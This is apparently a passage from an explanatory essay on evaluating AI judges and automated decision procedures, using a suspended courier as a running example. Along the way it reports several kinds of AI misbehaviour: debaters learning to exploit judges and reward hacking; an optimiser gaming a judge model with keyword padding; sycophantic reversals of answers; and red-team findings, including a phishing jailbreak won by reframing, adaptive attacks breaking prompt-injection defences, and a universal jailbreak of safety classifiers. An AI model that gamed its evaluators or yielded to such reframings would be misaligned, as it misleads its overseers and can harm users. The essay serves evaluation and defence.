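The improvements after debate are statistically significant, and the small fall with a single adviser is not. But the first group started below 50%, so judges who guessed the second time would also have improved. Its percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that debate moves people away from mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leaves them with reliable ones.

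The comparison is also a little unfair to the adviser, because the researchers chose which statement it defended and often assigned it the false one. That is a reasonable model of a platform that defends every suspension, but not of an adviser who chooses which answer to support.

The two voting results come from a reanalysis of people who had already judged debates, so they don't independently confirm the first. In a weighted vote, each person's vote counts in proportion to her confidence. If two reviewers favour suspension with confidence of 50 and 40 out of 100, and a third opposes it with 95, the third wins by 95 to 90. This is sensible only if confident people are more often right, which was the case here. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% answered correctly overall, but of those who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% did. (The judge models in Dutta and Moharir's tests were confident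 about everything, so weighting their votes would have achieved little.)

If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Voting should therefore raise accuracy after the debate, from 57.6% to about 61%, but lower it before the debate, from 41.3% to about 37%. A platform that uses panels has to get its individual reviewers above 50% accuracy first.

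Groups that discussed the debate after reading it were no more accurate afterward (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Discussion with two language models, each assigned one of the statements, didn't significantly improve accuracy either. These results suggest having the reviewers on an appeals panel read both sides' arguments and vote separately, which is also cheaper than a meeting.

### AI systems as judges

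Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models that all scored lower than the debaters on standard tests. The results below are for models that were not told what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
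| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so debate could add little and could still confuse them. The accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell to chance. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief before the debate, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other large-company models they tested. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to overturn something the judge already believes. That fits the earlier experiments they cite, in which debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.

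In these tests, using several copies of a weak judge did not reliably make up for its weakness. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain, and requiring identical judges to agree cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, so the panels mostly converged on whichever view had more votes at the start.

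Panels that mixed models from several companies did better than panels of identical judges. With seven judges, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the identical panels' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to change their answers when they were wrong than when they were right, and the reverse was true in the identical panels. But the researchers also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so they can't tell whether the variety of models or of backgrounds made the difference.

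### Debate as a reward signal

Developers also want to use judges in training, where a model can be rewarded for the answers a judge marks right. But whenever the judge marks a wrong answer right, training reinforces the mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate makes the judge's marks more accurate.

In their version, a *proposer* solves a problem and defends its solution, and a *critic* says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to argue for something it considers false. A weaker model then judges the solution. In the baseline, there is no critic, so the judge sees only the proposer's side. The researchers used 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, for which they could check answers automatically.

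They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
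|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings but not in the last two. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held only where debate helped: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairings, judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. This explanation is plausible but far from established, because there were only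 five pairings and the most capable models were among those where debate helped.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and using a second proposer instead of a critic didn't close the gap in the programming tasks. For a platform, one independent objection that somebody checks may help more than a long exchange. The reviewer can test the courier's underpass argument, for example, on other traces from the same place.

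### When debaters learn the judge's weaknesses

Elasky and colleagues tested the marks but did not train a model on them. Training is a harder test because it rewards whatever wins, including tricks. For example, if a judge tends to believe the side that quotes more numbers, a debater will learn to quote more of them.

Some of the judge's biases may do little harm because both debaters can exploit them equally, but those that favour the false side are dangerous. For instance, if the judge prefers simple explanations, a debater with a simple but false explanation has an advantage over one with a true but complicated one, however long both have trained.

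Evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found that training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less *reward hacking* (earning rewards without doing what the developers wanted) than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. The panel results above offer some support for diverse juries, but those debaters had not been trained against the juries they faced.

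Even without debate, a judge model can reward wording over substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to get better ratings from a judge model. In one of Wahi's systems, the judge compared the model's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's reasons. Explanations containing certain keywords were more likely to pass, and the software ended up wrapping every explanation in them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding defects. An opposing advocate could have pointed out the padding, but that would have helped only if the judge gave the objection more weight than the keywords.

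### How much the better advocate matters

A judge should respond to good arguments without letting the more skilful advocate win regardless of the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this for 20 judge configurations, many of which differed only in how much reasoning the model did. They used 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates. Each wrote five arguments for each side of each case when given only the facts, and five more when given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, for a total of 1,200 arguments across the four models.

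In each trial, a judge read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, an advocate's identity would make no difference if the judge looked only at the merits of the case, and each advocate would win about half the time. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other, the judge's *pairwise persuadability* is

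|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

The measure for two advocates is the difference between their numbers of wins, divided by twice the number of trials. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 50/200 = 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's share of wins. For a group of advocates, the measure is the sum of the differences for all pairs, divided by twice the total number of trials. If a second pair split 100 trials 55 to 45, the group figure would be (50 + 10)/400 = 0.15.

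Across the 20 configurations, the group figure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58 to 70% of the time on average. In the most unequal pairing, with DeepSeek's chat model as the judge, it won about 90% of the time. The courier should therefore worry if the platform can afford a better advocate than she can. However, the cases were deliberately hard and had no agreed answer, so some of the effect may come from judges responding properly to better arguments.

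Suttle and Lillis found that an advocate model given the real lawyers' arguments beat the same model without them in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100, barely more than chance. Both graduates and the judge models ranked GPT-5.1 highest. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The judge models seem to respond partly to substance and partly to features that trained lawyers don't care about.

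A low score can be a good sign or a bad one. The judge may form her own view of the case and give the same verdict whoever argues it, or she may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and pick a winner more or less at random. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers also swapped the order of the parties in trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. In a second test, they gave judges a single argument against the conclusion they had reached from the facts alone.

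| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate, on average | Verdicts that changed when the order changed | Conclusions that changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |

GPT-5.1 and Magistral have practically the same score, but GPT-5.1's verdicts mostly don't change in response to arguments, while Magistral's shift toward almost any argument presented alone. When Magistral is given both sides' arguments, they largely cancel out. A platform that chose its judge by this score alone would pick GPT-5-nano, which has the lowest score in the study but is one of the worst judges, since more than half of its verdicts depended on which side came first.

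Some models changed their conclusions more often when the opposing argument came as a reply to their own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger reasoning allowance, changed its conclusion in 11% of cases when it received only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 55% when it also saw its earlier answer and the argument appeared as a user's objection. This looks like a tendency to agree with the user. A contest between two advocates largely removes that tendency because there is no single user to agree with. The difference is a good reason not to let a model hear an appeal from the losing party alone.

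A platform can guard against order effects by running every case in both orders and sending it to a person if the verdicts differ. With the steadiest judge in these tests, 11% of cases would go to a person. The platform can also give the courier the same advocate model it uses itself, although the two would still have access to different evidence.

### Dividing the judge's work

Another response to weak judging is to give a model less to decide. Wahi argues that a single judge model collects the facts, weighs them favourably, weighs them critically and reaches a verdict all at once, and that these jobs are incompatible. His judges skipped the criticism. One gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that leaked memory and would eventually crash, while a human expert gave it 1. In September 2026, he proposed dividing the work among four roles, each with its own prompt.

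1. The *Examiner* lists the relevant facts and may not score or characterise anything.
2. The *Advocate* argues for the highest score that those facts support.
3. The *Challenger* argues for a lower one. Certain findings trigger a fixed cap, so that a confirmed serious memory leak, for example, limits robustness to 2 out of 5.
4. The *Adjudicator* checks the Challenger's findings against the list of facts, applies any caps, and writes its reasons before its scores.

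In a version for couriers, the Examiner would record the jump in the courier's trace, the route and the restaurant's log. If the Challenger showed that honest couriers' traces often jump at the same spot, a cap might keep the fraud score below the level for suspension, no matter how eloquently the platform's advocate argued. The dispute would then be about whether traces often jump there, which a reviewer can check. The courier would also know in advance what she had to show.

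Wahi has not run this design and makes no claims about its performance. The closest evidence comes from his attempt to improve a single judge that scored the quality of 54 software projects. He changed its instructions in stages and counted how often its score exactly matched the reference score.

| Stage | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 |
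| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 |
| 3 | Caps for memory leaks | 25 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 |
| 5 | Caps for leaks in user interfaces | 23 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 |

The caps, the most distinctive part of the proposal, brought no improvement here. A supporter could reply that they were only instructions, which a lenient judge can fail to apply because it doesn't notice the defect, and that a separate Challenger would have to look for it. The last stage also appears to have kept the caps, so they may have helped once the judge had to give its reasons first. But putting the reasons first gained only five projects over the previous stage and three over the original, in a single run. A model calibrated against human experts had also produced 39 of the 54 reference scores.

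In Elasky and colleagues' study of debate, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims. If all four roles use the same model, the Challenger may miss the same defects that the single judge missed, in which case no cap will apply. A fair test would use cases scored by people to compare the four roles with a single judge that gives its reasons first and uses the same amount of computing. It should also include a version in which ordinary code applies the caps, because an Adjudicator that is free to reject a finding can still be persuaded to do so.

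## Testing for the worst case before deployment

A platform should find out whether Wahi's four roles judge better than one model before couriers' incomes depend on the procedure. Running it on a large sample of past cases and counting its mistakes gives an average error rate, which can look good even if the procedure fails badly for the people most likely to complain.

Suppose the platform runs its fraud detector on 10,000 traces from couriers it knows to be honest.

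| Where the courier was riding | Traces | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open streets | 9,000 | 240 | 2.7% |
| Among tall buildings | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Underpasses | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The platform can truthfully report an error rate of 5% even though the detector flags half of all honest riders in the underpass where the courier says she was. These rates don't matter to a cheat, who needs only one false trace that passes and can keep trying until he finds it.

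Measuring average accuracy estimates the procedure's mean error over randomly drawn cases, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A *red team* instead tries to make the procedure fail, searching for the largest error among the cases an opponent could produce, however rare they are.

### What the testers have to specify

A red team's result means little unless the team writes down what it tried. The *threat model* describes what the opponent wants, knows and can change. The *family of inputs* is the set of cases the test covers. The *budget* limits the attacker's attempts, time or money, and the *failure criterion* defines what counts as a failure. The courier's platform needs at least two quite different tests.

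| | Protecting honest couriers | Stopping cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Nobody is cheating, but the signal is poor | A cheat knows the published terms and sees which of his attempts succeed |
| Family of inputs | Genuine traces recorded in underpasses | Any false trace that a phone can send |
| Budget | 200 traces | 1,000 attempts on 20 accounts |
| Failure criterion | The detector flags more than 10% | One false trace earns an order and scores below 0.8 |

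The attacker's message budget and the criterion for failure can change the result considerably. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacker model try to get five kinds of forbidden content out of each of three language models, with up to ten messages per conversation. Judges scored each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable content), and a consensus score of 4 counted as a failure. Four of the 15 conversations ended in failure, three of them on the first message. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email but complied when the attacker described it as a security-awareness exercise. A one-message budget would have missed that failure. Counting a score of 3 (general content that nobody could act on) as a failure might have raised the total.

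An *adaptive attack* is redesigned with knowledge of the defence. If the platform starts rejecting traces with impossible speeds, jumping 1.5 kilometres will no longer work, and the defence will pass a test that only replays old attacks. But a cheat who knows about the check will move his false position along the road at 20 kilometres an hour. The prompt-based defences in Wang and colleagues' study were less effective once the attack could adapt to them.

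### Letting the defence choose the test

Software also produces evidence in criminal trials, where a conviction can mean years in prison. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose that the defence should choose the test cases on which a court judges such software. Their main example is *probabilistic genotyping*, which compares the defendant's DNA with DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people. It estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the crime-scene DNA is if the defendant contributed to it than if a random unrelated person did.

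A defendant can be in the same position as Huang and Grote's patient, who doubted a generally accurate health model. Abebe and colleagues imagine a tool that is always right for 99% of mixtures and always wrong for the other 1%. If the defendant's mixture is in that 1%, the tool will be wrong in her case.

In their definition, a tool *A* takes an input from a set *Z* of possible inputs and returns an output. *Q* is a distribution over *Z*, in effect a population of similar cases, and *F* is a family of such distributions. A test called check(*A*, *Q*) returns "Pass" if the tool performs acceptably on *Q* and "Fail" otherwise. The tool passes *robust adversarial testing* if

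check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*.

The tool therefore fails if it does badly on even one population, however well it does on the others. It should not fail because of a single bad input, since the defence could then pick a case it already knows the tool gets wrong. Abebe and colleagues want the defence to choose both *F* and the check, including its threshold.

Suppose a crime-scene sample has two contributors, contains 100 to 200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram) and was analysed on a particular manufacturer's equipment. One person probably contributed two to four times as much DNA as the other. The defence could test the software on three populations of two-person mixtures: those with a similar quantity of DNA, those analysed on the same equipment, and those with a similar ratio between contributors. Abebe and colleagues describe the same approach for other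 software. If a tool claims to recognise a defendant in video shot at night, the defence should test it on night-time video. A gunshot detector that works well on a quiet street may work badly near traffic or fireworks. The researchers offer these tests as illustrations and did not run them on real products.

The defence would use the pooled data from existing validation studies. It would pick a feature of the case, such as 100 picograms of DNA, and measure the error rate on all the samples with 95 to 105 picograms. It would repeat this for other features and for combinations of them. If a group has too few samples for a confident estimate, the tool fails the test, which in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the software.

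For the courier, *F* might contain traces from underpasses, traces from her phone model and traces from the same time of evening. With a threshold of 10%, the detector passes when tested on all traces together but fails her test because of its results on the underpass traces.

The proposal has a statistical problem if *F* is large. A review of DNA software lists more than 20 factors that affect its performance. Matching on two of 20 factors at a time gives 190 groups. If a sound tool has a 5% chance of failing each check through bad luck, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing them all is less than 0.01%. Real groups overlap, so the true chance would be higher, but the defence could still make almost any tool fail by testing enough groups. A court could limit the number of groups in advance or require stronger evidence of failure in each. Abebe and colleagues accept that a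 family that is too large or too specific would rule out all statistical software. The rules of evidence keep out irrelevant test cases, but the framework doesn't specify what happens when the prosecution disputes the defence's choices.

### The dispute over access to DNA software

None of this is possible unless the defence can run the software. Developers often call their code a trade secret, and courts have disagreed about whether defendants may see it. The best-known disputes involve TrueAllele, a genotyping program made by Cybergenetics.

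In *State v. Pickett*, the DNA analysis program TrueAllele connected the defendant to a murder. The opinion published by New Jersey Courts says that the state's expert had designed the program and that the trial judge refused the defence access to its source code before cross-examination. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) reports the court's ruling that withholding the code could substantially compromise the right to present a complete defence. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) notes that an independent expert could therefore examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence. The clinic's staff had filed a brief in favour of access. But access can be nearly useless in practice. Abebe and colleagues describe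 a TrueAllele case in which the company first offered the code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes.

National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) describes how a federal appeals court reached a different result in *United States v. Anderson*. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identification. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele returned a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The court allowed the evidence and refused him the source code because it considered the independent testing sufficient. It cited 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, as well as similar results from five unaffiliated programs and a false-positive rate of 0.005%.

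That rate, one false match in 20,000 comparisons, is impressive, but it is an average. If all of the errors occurred in a type of mixture that made up 0.1% of the tests, the rate for that type would be 5%. Anderson's strongest argument would have been that his sample belonged to such a type. To find out, he would have needed tests of the software on similar samples. Abebe and colleagues point out that source code can reveal programming mistakes, but measuring error rates requires running the program. They also cite a review of eight validation studies of TrueAllele. The company's chief executive co-authored seven of them, and the eighth thanked him for his guidance.

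The 11.5 trillion figure is correct only if the statistical model is right and the laboratory made no mistakes. If errors gave one innocent person in 20,000 such a result, the result could multiply the odds of guilt by no more than 20,000. Most false matches probably come with much smaller ratios, so the true limit for a ratio this large may be a lot higher, but nobody can establish a ratio of trillions to one by testing.

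Cybergenetics' press release *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* says that courts have admitted TrueAllele evidence 51 times after a challenge. It also says the company offers legal teams a working copy of the program, subject to its access policies, and confidential access to the code. A working copy on reasonable terms may help a defendant more than the code. The number of admissions doesn't measure accuracy, and a judge who relies on earlier admissions doesn't test the program again.

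### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. It does not clearly cover a party who submits a machine's output without an expert, for instance through the technician who ran the machine. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output. It would not have affected a case like Pickett's, where an expert presented the results.

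The rule has not been adopted and may never be. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics thought the draft too broad, and the American Association for Justice warned that it could make routine evidence such as geolocation data harder to admit. Others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to move ahead. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by the committee's chair, Furman, sets out a revised version that covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything "machine-generated" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. This version would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026)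 estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee heard from outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. They struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) had reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

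The draft's explanatory note is useful even if the rule is never adopted. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can access it. Abebe and colleagues make much the same demands. Judges can already ask both questions under Rule 702, since an expert must show that the method works on the facts of the case.

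### What zero failures prove

Suppose the platform tests its detector on *n* random traces and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the platform can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 clean trials.

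This bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as the procedure will face in use. It also applies only to the average failure rate across that mix. If 2% of traces come from underpasses, only about six of the 300 trials came from there, and six trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in underpasses.

The bound from random trials doesn't protect against someone who searches for a false trace that gets past the detector. Suppose one in 10,000 false traces does. The platform's 300 random trials would have a 97% chance of missing this weakness. A cheat who used a program to try 30,000 variations would have a 95% chance of finding a trace that works. He could then reuse it or sell it to other couriers, and the detector's failure rate on their traces would be close to 100%. The platform can make the search harder by limiting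 how many attempts each account gets and by not reporting scores, but the weakness would remain.

### Proof that no small change matters

With *certified robustness*, the developer proves that no change to an input within a set distance alters the output, rather than trying individual attacks. No attack within that distance can then succeed, even if the attacker has unlimited resources.

One widely used method is *randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The developer adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. If a large majority of the copies agree, a small shift in the original input can't change that answer. For a yes-or-no decision, this guarantee covers shifts smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the standard deviation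 of the noise, *p* is the share of copies that give the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose the platform adds noise of 10 metres to each coordinate in a trace, and the model clears 99% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the decision to clear the courier can't change unless the trace moves by more than 23 metres. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. An attacker could therefore move one position by 23 metres, or all 100 positions in a trace by 2.3 metres each, without any effect. (The platform has to estimate the 99% from a sample of copies, so the guarantee itself holds with high confidence rather than certainty.)

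The courier's trace jumped 1,500 metres, so the certificate doesn't apply to her case. A cheat isn't limited to changes of 23 metres either. Certificates work best when an opponent has to keep changes small, and fraudsters seldom have to. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of up to 0.5, measured the same way on pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a typical image shifts each value by about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

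A certificate is also not evidence that the decision is right, since the platform could just as easily certify the suspension of an honest courier.

### "An equally good model would have cleared me"

A procedure that withstands every attack on its inputs can still be challenged on the grounds that an equally accurate model would have decided differently. Researchers call such conflicts between models *predictive multiplicity*. Freiesleben and colleagues' bound measures how damaging this challenge is in a single case. A platform can also measure how many of its decisions could be challenged this way.

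Two models that are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Out of 10,000 couriers, each model gets 1,000 wrong, so if they never err on the same courier, they disagree on 2,000 of them, or 20%. If their errors are independent, the figure is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and if they make identical errors, it is zero. With more models, disagreement can affect many more couriers. If ten models each err on a different tenth of the couriers, all ten are 90% accurate, but every courier could point to one that disagrees with the rest.

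Models trained on the same data tend to share many of their errors, so real rates are usually lower. The rate between Bordt and colleagues' two diabetes models, for example, was 6%. But rates can still be high. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the effect on American data about reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. Across all the models within that margin, the prediction for 44% of people could change depending on which model was chosen.

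The 44% figure is a poor measure of how many people have a good objection, because a courier with enough computing power can probably find some nearly equivalent model that clears her, just as the platform could find one that suspends her. The share of comparable models that would clear her matters more than whether one exists. That share depends on which models count as comparable, so the platform should define the pool before it knows whose case is in dispute.

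One remedy is to average the models' scores or let them vote. This makes the outcome depend less on accidents of training, such as the random starting point, but an average of 0.81 can hide strong disagreement among the models. Another remedy is to abstain when the models disagree. Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson combined voting with abstention in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2022). Their method decides a case only if the vote is too lopsided to be plausibly due to chance. With ten models and a 5% significance level, a simple version needs at least nine votes on one side, so a 6–4 split over the courier would go to a human reviewer. The method eliminated inconsistent predictions on several standard datasets, and on some of them it abstained in as few as 1.5% of cases.

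Abstention takes staff time, and it doesn't settle what happens to the courier while she waits. The models can also agree on the wrong answer. If no model in the pool was trained on a genuine trace from an underpass, all ten may vote to suspend her.

### What red teams miss

Recent evidence suggests that red teams often find much less than a determined opponent would. Most of this evidence concerns attacks on language models, so it is more relevant to a model that reads appeals than to one that scores traces.

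In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences against malicious prompts. The developers of most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Using adaptive attacks and larger budgets, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The developers had presumably reported their results honestly, but they had tested against attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

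Low success rates per attempt can be just as misleading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded (more than 60,000), but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 95%.

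Anthropic has come closest to directly comparing a hired red team with the public. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2025), describes filters designed to stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous weapons. Invited testers spent over 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on most of the forbidden questions. The company then opened a demonstration to the public, and within about a week four people had passed all eight of its levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't exact, because the early version also refused many harmless requests, which made it harder to break. It still suggests that a larger and more varied group finds things that a selected one does not. Contestants also follow rules, while a real fraudster might pay someone at the restaurant to mark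 an order as collected.

Automated red teams are practical to run after every update, but finding no failures may only mean that the attacker was weak. In preliminary tests, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Counting those refusals as failed attacks makes the target look far safer than it is. He trained an attacker model to avoid this, but it still refused three times in about 41 rounds against Gemini 3.1 Pro. His results also can't rank the three targets, because four failures in 15 conversations are compatible with a true failure rate between about 8% and 55%.

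A platform can estimate how many weaknesses its red teams have missed by hiring two teams that work separately. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five. If some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, both teams will find the easy ones, and the estimate will be too low.

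### Who scores the attacks

A red team that makes thousands of attempts usually needs a model to judge which ones worked. In *Know Thy Judge*, Francisco Eiras and colleagues (2025) tested models used as judges. Changing only the style of the replies raised the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered replies to deceive the judges, some judges classed every harmful reply as safe.

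Owiredu-Ashley used the median score of three judges so that one erratic judge could not decide a result alone. But the judges were the three models he was attacking, so each scored its own replies as well as the others'. He warns that a judge trained to be cautious may score too conservatively and undercount successful attacks.

Missed failures weaken the 3/*n* bound. If the judge detects only 60% of failures, a clean result in 300 trials is only as strong as one in 180 trials with a perfect judge, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. False alarms inflate the measured success rate of attacks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge detects 15 of them but also flags 5% of the 980 that failed. It reports 64 successes, fewer than a quarter of them real, and the measured rate is 6.4% instead of 2%. A person can check all 64 in an afternoon. The five that the judge missed are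 harder to find, because a random check of 100 of the other 936 attempts would miss all five more than half the time.

The platform can avoid most of these errors by using a recorded fact as its failure criterion. The order log records whether a false trace earned an order, so no model has to judge that.

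## Assurance cases and the search for defeaters

Tests cover particular cases over a particular period, so the platform still has to explain why good results justify using the procedure on next year's couriers. An *assurance case* is that explanation, written as a structured argument backed by evidence. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the property at issue is safety.

Companies in aerospace, railways and healthcare write assurance cases partly because testing alone can't show that the worst failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, note that a critical system in an airliner must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to run the system for around 115,000 years. So it also has to argue from how it designed and checked the system, and somebody has to judge whether the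 argument is any good.

### The parts of a case

The *claim* is the property the author wants to establish. The *evidence* consists of test results, records and analyses, and the *argument* is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. *Assumptions* are statements the author relies on without supporting them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, which requires the author to state assumptions explicitly.

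This arrangement owes a lot to Toulmin's layout, with his data as the evidence and his warrant as the argument. Toulmin also included a *rebuttal*, a circumstance in which the warrant does not apply. Safety engineers now look for such circumstances systematically and call them defeaters.

Long cases are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. In the most widely used notation, the *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), each type of element has its own shape. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the notation and an extension of it for recording challenges.

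Suppose the platform now has a person confirm every suspension and wants to show that wrongful suspensions stay below 1%. It must first specify whether it means 1% of honest couriers or 1% of suspensions. If it has 9,900 honest couriers and 100 cheats, and it suspends 89 of the honest couriers and 90 of the cheats, it has wrongly suspended only 0.9% of honest couriers, but about half of its suspensions are wrongful. The case below uses the stricter reading, 1% of suspensions.

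| Part | GSN symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal (rectangle) | Over the next six months, fewer than 1% of suspensions will fall on couriers who did not falsify their location |
| Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | Estimate last year's rate from an audit, then show that the coming months will be similar |
| First subclaim | Goal | Fewer than 1% of last year's suspensions were wrongful |
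| Its evidence | Solution (circle) | Investigators re-examined 400 random suspensions and found none wrongful |
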